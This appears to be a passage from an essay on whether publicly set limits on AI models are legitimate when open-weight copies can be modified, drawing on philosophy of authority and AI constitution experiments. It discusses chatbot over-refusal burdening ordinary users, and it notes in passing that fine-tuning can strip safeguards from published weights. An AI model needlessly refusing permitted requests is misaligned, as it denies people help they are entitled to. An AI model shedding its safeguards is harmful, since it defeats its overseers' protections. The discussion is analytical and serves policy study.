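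The institution also needs a way to apply the rule to each answer. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models for this purpose, released on October 29, 2025, under the same permissive license as gpt-oss. They are classifiers, which sort texts rather than chat. An ordinary safety classifier learns from thousands of labeled examples, without the policy behind the labels, so it must be retrained when the policy changes. gpt-oss-safeguard takes the written policy together with the text to be judged, then returns a judgment and its reasoning. Whoever runs it writes the policy and decides what to do with the result.

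Suppose a city government gives its managers a chatbot, and a panel of employees adopts the rule on discriminatory hiring. The city puts the panel's text into the classifier. When a manager asks how to avoid hiring women, the classifier checks the chatbot's draft answer and marks it as a breach because it supplies a plan without warning about the law. The city's software then blocks the draft or sends it back for revision. If the panel later changes the wording, the city pastes in the new text.

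OpenAI tested the models on several policies at once, counting an answer as correct only if it was right under every policy. They did better than the company's much larger GPT-5 model with reasoning, but slightly worse on a public set of chatbot conversations. OpenAI ran all of these tests itself. It acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that reasoning about every message is slow and expensive. In some of its recent launches, safety reasoning took up to 16 percent of all the computing. OpenAI reduces the cost by using small, fast classifiers to pick out the messages that need a closer look, and a city could do the same.

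The city should test the classifier on its own rule before relying on it. Hughes and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b, the general model from which the smaller safeguard model was made, to sort their forum threads into five categories. About 80 percent of the threads it marked as relevant were relevant, but it almost always put them in the wrong category. The researchers had checked 100 threads beforehand and found the results acceptable, but fewer than five of those belonged to the two categories that mattered most to them, too few to reveal the problem.

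Managers who ask for help with discrimination are probably rare as well, and a random sample of a city's chatbot conversations might contain none. The panel's members could write a test of a few hundred questions and answers, perhaps half of which break the rule, and label each one. If the members disagree about many of the labels, the rule needs clearer wording. If they agree but the classifier's labels differ from theirs, the city needs to rewrite the classifier's instructions or train a dedicated classifier.

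Because the policy is a text file, a city official could also weaken it in a minute without the managers noticing. The panel should decide in advance who may edit the file and ask the city to publish every version with its date.

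## What legitimacy a partly enforced limit can claim

A city that gives its managers a chatbot can apply a panel's rule on discriminatory hiring to every answer the chatbot writes, but not to a model that a manager runs at home. Whether the panel has still set a legitimate limit on AI depends on what it means by "legitimate" and whom it claims to bind.

Sociologists after Max Weber call power legitimate when the people under it believe it is rightful. Political philosophers ask whether that belief is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004, revised 2025) distinguishes a de facto authority, whose rules people generally obey because enough of them think it has the right to rule, from a legitimate authority, which actually has that right.

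People can see a rule-maker as legitimate when it doesn't deserve it. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) cites a survey in China in which respondents saw policies as more legitimate when they took the form of law, even without independent courts or guaranteed rights. This was true even of online censorship, though signs of fair treatment, such as being heard, had a larger effect. A company could therefore improve its standing by publishing orderly rules that change little in practice, which Abiri calls "legitimacy-washing". Opinion polls alone can't settle whether a public limit deserves acceptance.

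Philosophers also mean several things by authority. It can be a liberty to issue and enforce rules, whether or not anyone has a duty to obey, or a power to create duties, as a legislature does when it sets a speed limit. Some add a right to rule, which people have a duty to the ruler to respect. A company needs very little authority to apply a panel's rule on its own service, because it may already decline to write things, as a newspaper may decline an advertisement. It would need the power to create duties to say that a stranger with a private copy of the model *ought* to follow the panel's rule.

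### Whether a rule needs power behind it

One argument against the panel starts from the link between authority and power.

Premise 1: A rule-maker has authority only over people who generally follow its rules.

Premise 2: People who run modified copies of a model don't generally follow the panel's rule, and nobody can make them.

Conclusion: The panel has no authority over those people, however fair its procedure was.

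Three legal philosophers support the first premise. H. L. A. Hart held in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a legal system exists only if people generally obey its rules and officials accept common standards for identifying them. Hans Kelsen held in his *Pure Theory of Law* that a single rule also loses its validity if people permanently ignore it and officials never apply it. Joseph Raz gave a reason for such a condition in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Much of the case for political authority is that it can coordinate people, and a body that nobody follows can't do that.

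The best reply is that no law is fully enforced. Drivers break speed limits every day, yet the limits remain law. Hart's condition of general obedience applies to the legal system as a whole, so a single rule can stay valid even when many people disobey it. Kelsen required only that a rule have some minimum of effectiveness. If a panel's rule holds on most of the services people use, a few thousand uncensored models shouldn't invalidate it.

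The reply that every law is imperfectly enforced works well for a legislature and less well for a company's panel. A driver who speeds is breaking a law that applies to them. Someone who drives at the same speed in another country isn't breaking that law, so it would be odd to count them as a case of imperfect enforcement. A stranger who runs a modified model is not the company's customer and has usually agreed to nothing, so the company's rule doesn't apply to them. Only a legislature, or a license the stranger accepted, could bind them. The panel therefore can't count private copies among the violations that every law has.

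Raz's own theory gives some support to the panel's authority. His normal justification thesis is that someone has authority over you if you would follow the reasons that already apply to you better by obeying their directives than by using your own judgment. You already have reasons not to discriminate against women. If the panel understands those reasons better than a manager who is looking for a way around the law, the manager would do better to follow the panel even at home with a model that nobody can monitor, so on this reading the panel's authority doesn't depend on enforcement.

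The strength of Raz's reason for requiring effective power, though, depends on what kind of good the rule is meant to produce. A rule against helping managers discriminate in hiring does some good each time a manager gets no help, whatever other managers do. Under a rule that chatbots must identify themselves as AI when they post in public, readers can trust an unlabeled post only if nearly every chatbot complies. If half of all AI systems ignore the rule, those that obey it may even make the others more convincing. Raz's reason is therefore strong for the labeling rule and fairly weak for the hiring rule.

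Some of Raz's critics think his theory leaves out a special bond between rulers and the people they rule, which they believe political authority needs. Raz took up this objection in *The Problem of Authority* and considered whether consent or membership of a community might supply the bond. A panel of city employees has such a bond with the city's managers but not with a hobbyist abroad, even if the panel's judgment is better than the hobbyist's.

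### When the rule-maker exempts itself

In Lon Fuller's *The Morality of Law* (1964), King Rex tries to make law and fails in eight ways. In the last, he publishes good rules and then decides cases as if they didn't exist. Fuller thought that a government that announces rules makes a kind of bargain with its citizens, who plan their conduct around the rules and expect officials to apply them. If officials don't follow the declared rules, the government has broken the bargain, and the citizens' duty to obey weakens. Abiri lists Fuller's requirements that rules be general, public, prospective, clear and stable, but leaves out the requirement that official action match the rules, which a partly enforced limit is most likely to fail.

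*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) is an essay about the 79-page constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026. The constitution encourages Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But it covers only the general-access models. Anthropic writes there that some specialized models don't fully fit it, and told *Time* magazine that models for the US military wouldn't necessarily have the same constitution. When the Department of Defense demanded unrestricted use of Claude in February 2026, Anthropic held to two limits: no fully autonomous weapons and no mass surveillance of Americans. According to Abiri, those limits came from the contract, and the constitution played no part.

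Anthropic could answer that it did publish the exception. Fuller requires a rule-maker's conduct to match its declared rules, so a company can comply by declaring less. A constitution "for our general-access models" meets the requirement if the company applies it to those models, but a claim that Claude always refuses certain things would not meet it if the military used a different Claude.

Fuller's requirement concerns the conduct of officials, not the obedience of citizens. A developer that trains a limit into an open-weight model, tests it honestly and says that others can remove it has therefore met the requirement, even if thousands of people then do so. Fuller also thought that rules shouldn't demand the impossible. By that standard, a public rule could require developers to keep a model's weights private, but not to make sure that nobody ever removes a limit from published weights,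 because enough fine-tuning can undo any built-in safeguard.

The declared rule and the practice also differ when a model doesn't behave as its constitution describes. Frazier (2026), in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all concede that their models fall short of their published principles, and that Anthropic promises to disclose where a model departs from them in the report it issues with each model. Such disclosure keeps rule and practice reasonably close, provided the tests behind it cover the rule the public set.

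### Fair play between ordinary users and skilled ones

A limit on hosted services burdens the people who stay on them with mistaken refusals, while someone who can install a model avoids both the limit and the refusals. The complaint that this is unfair rests on a principle in Hart's 1955 essay *Are There Any Natural Rights?* When people restrict their own freedom under the rules of a joint scheme, they have a right to similar restraint from others who benefit from it. John Rawls developed this principle into a duty of fair play.

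Applied to AI, the argument runs like this:

Premise 1: A public bound is a joint scheme whose benefits, such as less fraud, go to everyone.

Premise 2: Ordinary users pay for the scheme with needless refusals and inconvenience.

Premise 3: Technically able users take the benefits and escape the cost.

Premise 4: It is unfair to make some people carry a scheme that others can leave at will.

Conclusion: The bound wrongs the users who remain under it.

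Robert Nozick's example of a neighborhood public address system casts doubt on applying the principle here. Some neighbors take turns entertaining everyone over the system. You have enjoyed listening, and now they tell you it is your day to run it. Nozick thought you owe them nothing, since you never asked for the entertainment. A hobbyist might say the same about a rule against crude jokes that a panel adopted without consulting hobbyists.

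Defenders of the principle answer that this excuse fails when the benefit is important enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Christopher Wellman and George Klosko, who hold that people owe their fair share toward goods such as basic security whether or not they accepted them. Protection against an engineered epidemic would surely qualify, but politeness from chatbots wouldn't. People with the skill to get around a model's limits therefore have a duty of fairness to respect only some of those limits, and the panel's vote alone doesn't determine which.

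A skilled user may also be contributing in a different way. Critics of fair play point out that someone who withholds taxes and gives the same money to Oxfam isn't a free rider, even if withholding them may be wrong for other reasons. Hugging Face's staff escaped the limits on closed models to investigate a break-in, so they were working toward the same end as the limits.

Even where a person who escapes a limit acts unfairly, it doesn't follow that the limit is illegitimate. Employers usually deduct income tax from wages, while people who work for cash can hide some of their income. This is unfair to employees, and it gives a government reasons to pursue tax evasion in the cash economy and to keep the burden on employees reasonable. Few people conclude that income tax is illegitimate. The argument from fair play is better understood as a demand that whoever runs the limit cut needless refusals,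 offer an appeal, and give people with a good reason a way to get an exemption, so that a security researcher or a nurse doesn't need a hobbyist's technical skills to get an answer.

Hart's principle also fits chatbots awkwardly. He was writing about people who restrain themselves, but when a chatbot refuses a request, the software restrains the user. Most ordinary users of a service with limits never wanted what it forbids, so their only sacrifice is the mistaken refusals. If these are very rare, the limit is hardly unfair to anyone who obeys it. But a limit on a subject such as sexual health, where honest questions resemble forbidden ones, could be quite unfair.

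### People who had no vote

Suppose someone in another country uses a modified image model to make a fake nude of a woman who has never used AI. She had no say in the developer's decision to publish the model, the modifier's decision to retrain it, or any panel's rules. According to a familiar democratic principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it.

Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) works out what this principle requires. We can't know whom a decision will affect until we know its outcome, and the outcome depends on who votes and what is on the agenda. Goodin argued that we would therefore have to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which is nearly everyone in the world. By that standard, no panel can legitimately set limits on AI models, because models affect people everywhere and a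 panel includes only a few of them. The thousand or so people whom Anthropic and OpenAI each consulted would be far too few.

If the argument is sound, it also counts against nearly every national law, since one country's decisions about carbon or interest rates affect people elsewhere. Goodin recognized that a world electorate was out of reach and considered other remedies, including letting a smaller group decide provided that outsiders limit what it may do to them or that it compensates them for harm. On a hosted service, a sponsor could similarly refuse to put the basic protection of outsiders to a vote, and let people who never used the service complain about what it produced.

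Many democratic theorists prefer a narrower principle, that the people a rule *binds* should have a say in it. By that standard a company's panel needs to represent the company's users, but not the woman in the picture, because the panel's rule doesn't bind her. Her complaint is that she wasn't protected, and it is mainly against the person who made the image, whoever supplied the tool, and a legislature that could have forbidden it. This seems right as far as it goes, but the principle would also allow a panel of users to vote for a rule that lets them harm non-users. A sponsor should therefore seat some people who bear the consequences, such as job applicants in the case of the hiring rule.

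A panel that claims to speak for everyone faces the objection that governing people well doesn't give it the right to govern them. A. John Simmons asks us to imagine a state that annexes its neighbor's territory and governs it justly. Most people feel that the annexation is still wrong. Anna Stilz explains this by people's interest in living under institutions that reflect their own judgments and priorities. If a well-run panel in one country announced rules for AI everywhere, it would be doing something similar, on a smaller scale, to people in other countries, and its good procedure at home wouldn't answer their complaint. Some of its rules might still bind them, because people everywhere have a duty not to help build a biological weapon, with or without the panel.

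### What it means that people can leave

Open-weight models weaken a publicly set limit because people can switch to them. For the same reason, the limit imposes less on those who stay. If a user could easily run another model but chooses a hosted service with public rules, that choice looks rather like consent to the rules.

John Locke held that people can consent tacitly, by staying and enjoying the benefits of a government. Simmons sets four conditions for this. Everyone must understand that the behavior counts as consent, it must be clear when and how to consent, consenting must not be difficult, and the consequences of refusing must not be too harmful. David Hume thought that residence in a country does not meet the last condition. He compared most citizens to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep who could leave only by jumping into the sea. A chatbot user can leave far more easily,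 although changing models takes some money and an afternoon, and the new model may be worse.

The more easily people can move to a model that serves them well without the limit, the more voluntary it is to stay and the less the limit prevents. A sponsor who claims that nobody can get around a limit therefore can't justify it by saying that users are free to leave, and will need better authority for it. Likewise, sponsors can't cite users' freedom to go elsewhere and also claim to have stopped what they might do there. The same limit could still be voluntary for some people and effective against others, since leaving is easy for a programmer and hard for a schoolchild.

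Hume's ship analogy still applies in some cases. A student can't choose another tutoring system, and a city manager may have no other chatbot at work. Where people can't leave, the institution can't treat their staying as consent, so it needs to give them a real vote and a real way to appeal.

The philosopher Lea Brilmayer raised a different doubt about silent agreement, which is that silence counts as agreement only if the person making the proposal has the standing to make it. If the chair of a board proposes a meeting and nobody objects, the members have agreed to it, but their silence would mean nothing if a window washer swung in through the window and proposed the same meeting. A company that runs a chatbot has standing to set rules for its own service. A panel that announces rules for "AI" has no such standing over people with private copies of a model, so it can't take their lack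 of protest as acceptance.

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman studied how organizations learn that they are getting worse. Members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. He didn't treat exit as proof of legitimacy. Easy exit can weaken voice, because the members who care most about quality leave first. His example was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad partly because their most demanding customers had moved their goods to trucks.

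The same could happen to a public process. The people who most often run into a limit, such as security researchers and novelists, know best where it is too strict. If they leave for open-weight models, the next panel will consist of people who have hardly noticed the limit, and it will probably report high satisfaction. CIP's community models lost their members' attention in a similar way. A sponsor can partly correct for this by inviting people who left to join the next round and asking them why they went.

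Exit can do nothing for third parties. The woman in the fake picture can't leave a service that she never joined.

### Shared standards, and control over use

Another argument for a partly enforced limit is that people can use it to state what they condemn, even if some disobey it. Cass Sunstein's *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996) pointed to laws against littering and laws that require owners to clean up after their dogs. Police rarely enforce these laws, but the laws can still change behavior by showing what decent neighbors do and giving others the confidence to object. A public rule that chatbots shouldn't help employers discriminate could work the same way. A personnel officer could cite it when a colleague proposes using a model that doesn't follow it.

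The expressive argument assumes an audience that knows about the rule and respects the people who made it. Social pressure is weaker on someone using a private model alone than on a dog owner without a bag, whose neighbors can see and disapprove. When everyone knows that people are ignoring a rule, the rule can also make the prohibited behavior seem normal. The argument is strongest for rules about conduct that sooner or later becomes public, such as hiring or publishing someone's picture. It also justifies less than sponsors may want, because it supports saying "we think AI systems shouldn't do this" but not "AI systems may not do this".

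Open weights can also be defended on democratic grounds. In *Democratising AI* (2023), Elizabeth Seger and her co-authors distinguish four meanings of democratizing AI: letting more people use it, letting more people develop it, spreading its profits, and giving more people influence over decisions about it, which they call governance. Publishing weights helps a great deal with use and development, but it can weaken governance because collective decisions then bind fewer people. On this view, a group that fails to bind a modified model loses some democratic control over AI, but there may also be a democratic gain, since people no longer depend on a few companies for what they may ask.

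Each person's control over their own model is a valuable kind of liberty, but it isn't collective self-government, which sometimes requires individuals to accept a decision they voted against. Seger and her co-authors concluded that releasing a model doesn't by itself democratize AI, and that people could also decide democratically whether to release it. A public that voted to publish a model's weights, knowing that the model's limits could then be removed, could claim more legitimacy for the result than a public that found out afterwards.

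### Who should write AI constitutions

Legal scholars are debating a closely related question, whether a company may write the rules for its own models. They have focused mostly on who should write the rules and much less on copies of a model that the rule-writer can't control.

Abiri (2024) argues in *Public Constitutional AI* that Anthropic's method lacks two things that make authority acceptable, because people can't follow how a model reaches a particular answer and no political community backs the rules. He proposes that the public of each jurisdiction write a constitution, which developers would have to use to train every sufficiently large or capable model operating there, public or private.

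The drafting would follow what constitutional scholars call an hourglass. Schools and campaigns would first teach people about AI, and anyone could then submit proposals through hearings and online consultations. A small group of experts and representatives would write the text, partly in private so that they could bargain. The public would then approve it in a referendum or through an elected body. "AI courts" would hear complaints and publish decisions, which developers would use as examples when training later models. A government could make companies comply by fining them or by shielding those that follow the constitution from some legal liability. Independent auditors would test the results.

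This is much closer to real authority than a survey that a company runs and may ignore, because the public has the final vote and a legislature uses its power to bind every provider. In the United States, however, a court might treat a compulsory constitution as compelled speech, a question Abiri leaves open.

*Public Constitutional AI* discusses models beyond the rule-maker's control mainly in terms of companies that operate across borders and may not want to train a separate model for each country. Abiri adds that small or poor states may lack the means to enforce a constitution. He calls these problems inherent tensions of globalization and leaves them outside the article's scope. Enforcement is at least as difficult with open weights, because a duty to train a model on the constitution ends when training ends. A developer could comply fully and publish the weights, and someone else could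 then remove the constitution's principles through further training.

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri recommends three principles for regulators. Integration means making the rules in bodies that people already accept as lawmakers. Familiarity means explaining the rules in forms that people know, with stable terms and a public record of changes. Contestation means giving anyone affected by a decision a prompt, impartial review, with a remedy if the decision was wrong. He allows for local additions to the rules of models that companies offer worldwide, since a single global set of rules would rarely be accepted everywhere.

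The principles are sensible for hosted services, and a sponsor could adopt most of them now. But they all assume a provider who publishes the rulebook, answers appeals and corrects mistakes. The article doesn't mention open-weight or modified models. On a private copy there is nobody to appeal to, because the user and the provider are the same person, and anyone harmed by that person must go to a court or the police.

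*Corporations Constituting Intelligence* considers models outside the constitution, but only the military and specialized models that Anthropic itself controls. Anthropic could apply its constitution to those models and chose a contract instead. A company can't do the same for a copy that a stranger runs. Abiri concludes that only public institutions can settle questions such as whether AI should pick bombing targets. But in his own example, the public institution was the Department of Defense, which wanted fewer limits and labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk when the company refused. A legislature might have done better, but a rule written by a public institution isn't necessarily stricter or wiser.

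The essay also charges, a little too strongly, that Anthropic proved that public input works and then ignored it, since the 2026 constitution never mentions the 2023 experiment. Anthropic reported in its 2024 model card for Claude 3 that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights taken from that experiment. But one principle is very little when the experiment produced a whole constitution, and the essay is still right on its main point, that the company was free to take as much or as little as it liked.

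Frazier writes for a working group of academics and practitioners who are collecting research questions about AI constitutions. He asks what gives any process the right to bind a private company. He also suggests that people may not need to agree on one correct set of values, and that the public might instead set the bounds within which models may differ. That would suit a world with many open-weight models, where models already differ. But the research agenda doesn't discuss open-weight models, and its section on enforcement is deliberately left blank for others to fill in. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* treats a model as something like a judge who must interpret its constitution, which is a separate problem from whether the constitution applies to it.

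### Three claims that a sponsor might make

Sponsors tend to describe their results broadly, and the broader the description, the more they have to prove. The table lists three claims in order of ambition. A sponsor should be able to answer yes to every question in a row of the table before using the wording in that row's first column.

| Claim | Participation | Decision power | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
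| "The public set the rules of this service" | The participants resemble the service's users and include people its answers may harm. They knew which service they were deciding about. | The sponsor promised beforehand to adopt the result, or to give public reasons for each departure. Participants approved the final wording. | The rule applies in the app, the API and customized versions, and the sponsor lists any exceptions. Tests show that it usually holds. |
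| "The public set the rules of models sold here" | Everyone in the jurisdiction had a vote or a representative, whether or not they use AI. | A legislature, or a regulator acting under its authority, made the rule binding on every seller and can punish breaches. | The rule covers foreign providers, hosts of open-weight models and weights that people give away. Most relevant use complies, and the sponsor admits what happens on private copies. |
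| "The public set the rules of AI" | People in every country had a fair chance to take part, directly or through governments that represent them. | Governments agreed to the rule and can enforce it against developers, hosts and modifiers. | The rule generally holds on private and modified copies as well. |

The table doesn't include a number for "usually", "most" or "generally", because none of the theories of authority supplies one. A sponsor can avoid arguing over a threshold by publishing a dated estimate of reach next to the claim, so that readers can judge whether 60 percent is enough. The word "sold" in the second claim also needs care, because developers give open weights away and a rule that covered only sales would miss the models that matter most here. The EU's AI Act avoids this by also covering providers who charge nothing.

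A rule can do badly on one criterion and well on the others. A ban passed by a freely elected legislature has excellent participation and decision power but may have poor reach over private copies. The legislature can still honestly claim to have made the law on models sold in its country. A company that applies its own rule to every customer has excellent reach over its service but no public participation.

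No existing process comes close to meeting the third claim. No process can currently meet it for limits on conduct, such as fairness or politeness, because anyone with the weights can retrain a model. Governments might meet it for a narrow capability if they all stopped developers from publishing models with that capability before any were published.

Anthropic's experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project is a good process to test because the researchers documented it fully. The most modest claim to test is that the public set the rules of a service.

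| Requirement | What happened | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Participants resemble the users | The participants were all American adults with some familiarity with generative AI, while people use Claude in dozens of countries. | Partly |
| People whom its answers may harm take part | Some participants were surely in this position, but the researchers didn't recruit for it. | Partly |
| Participants knew what they were deciding | The researchers told them about an AI chatbot, but not about a particular service. | Partly |
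| The sponsor promised to adopt the result | The exercise was research, and no promise covered Claude. | No |
| Participants approved the final wording | They voted on statements, and the researchers wrote the final text. | No |
| The rule applies across the service | The researchers trained a separate model for comparison. One principle later went into Claude 3. | No |
| Tests show that the rule usually holds | The team had no measure of whether the model obeyed its constitution. | No |

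The experiment more clearly fails to support the claim about models sold in the United States, since no legislature was involved and no other company had to do anything. Better recruitment wouldn't have changed either result, because the experiment was weakest on decision power and reach. If Anthropic had promised to use the public constitution for Claude, let the participants approve the final text, and published tests of each principle on every version it offered, it could have made the first claim about its American service. It would still have had to acknowledge that the rule applied only on its own computers.

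Anthropic could truthfully claim something narrower, though still of some interest. About a thousand American adults proposed and ranked principles for a chatbot, researchers trained a model on an edited version of them, and the company adopted one of the principles in a product.
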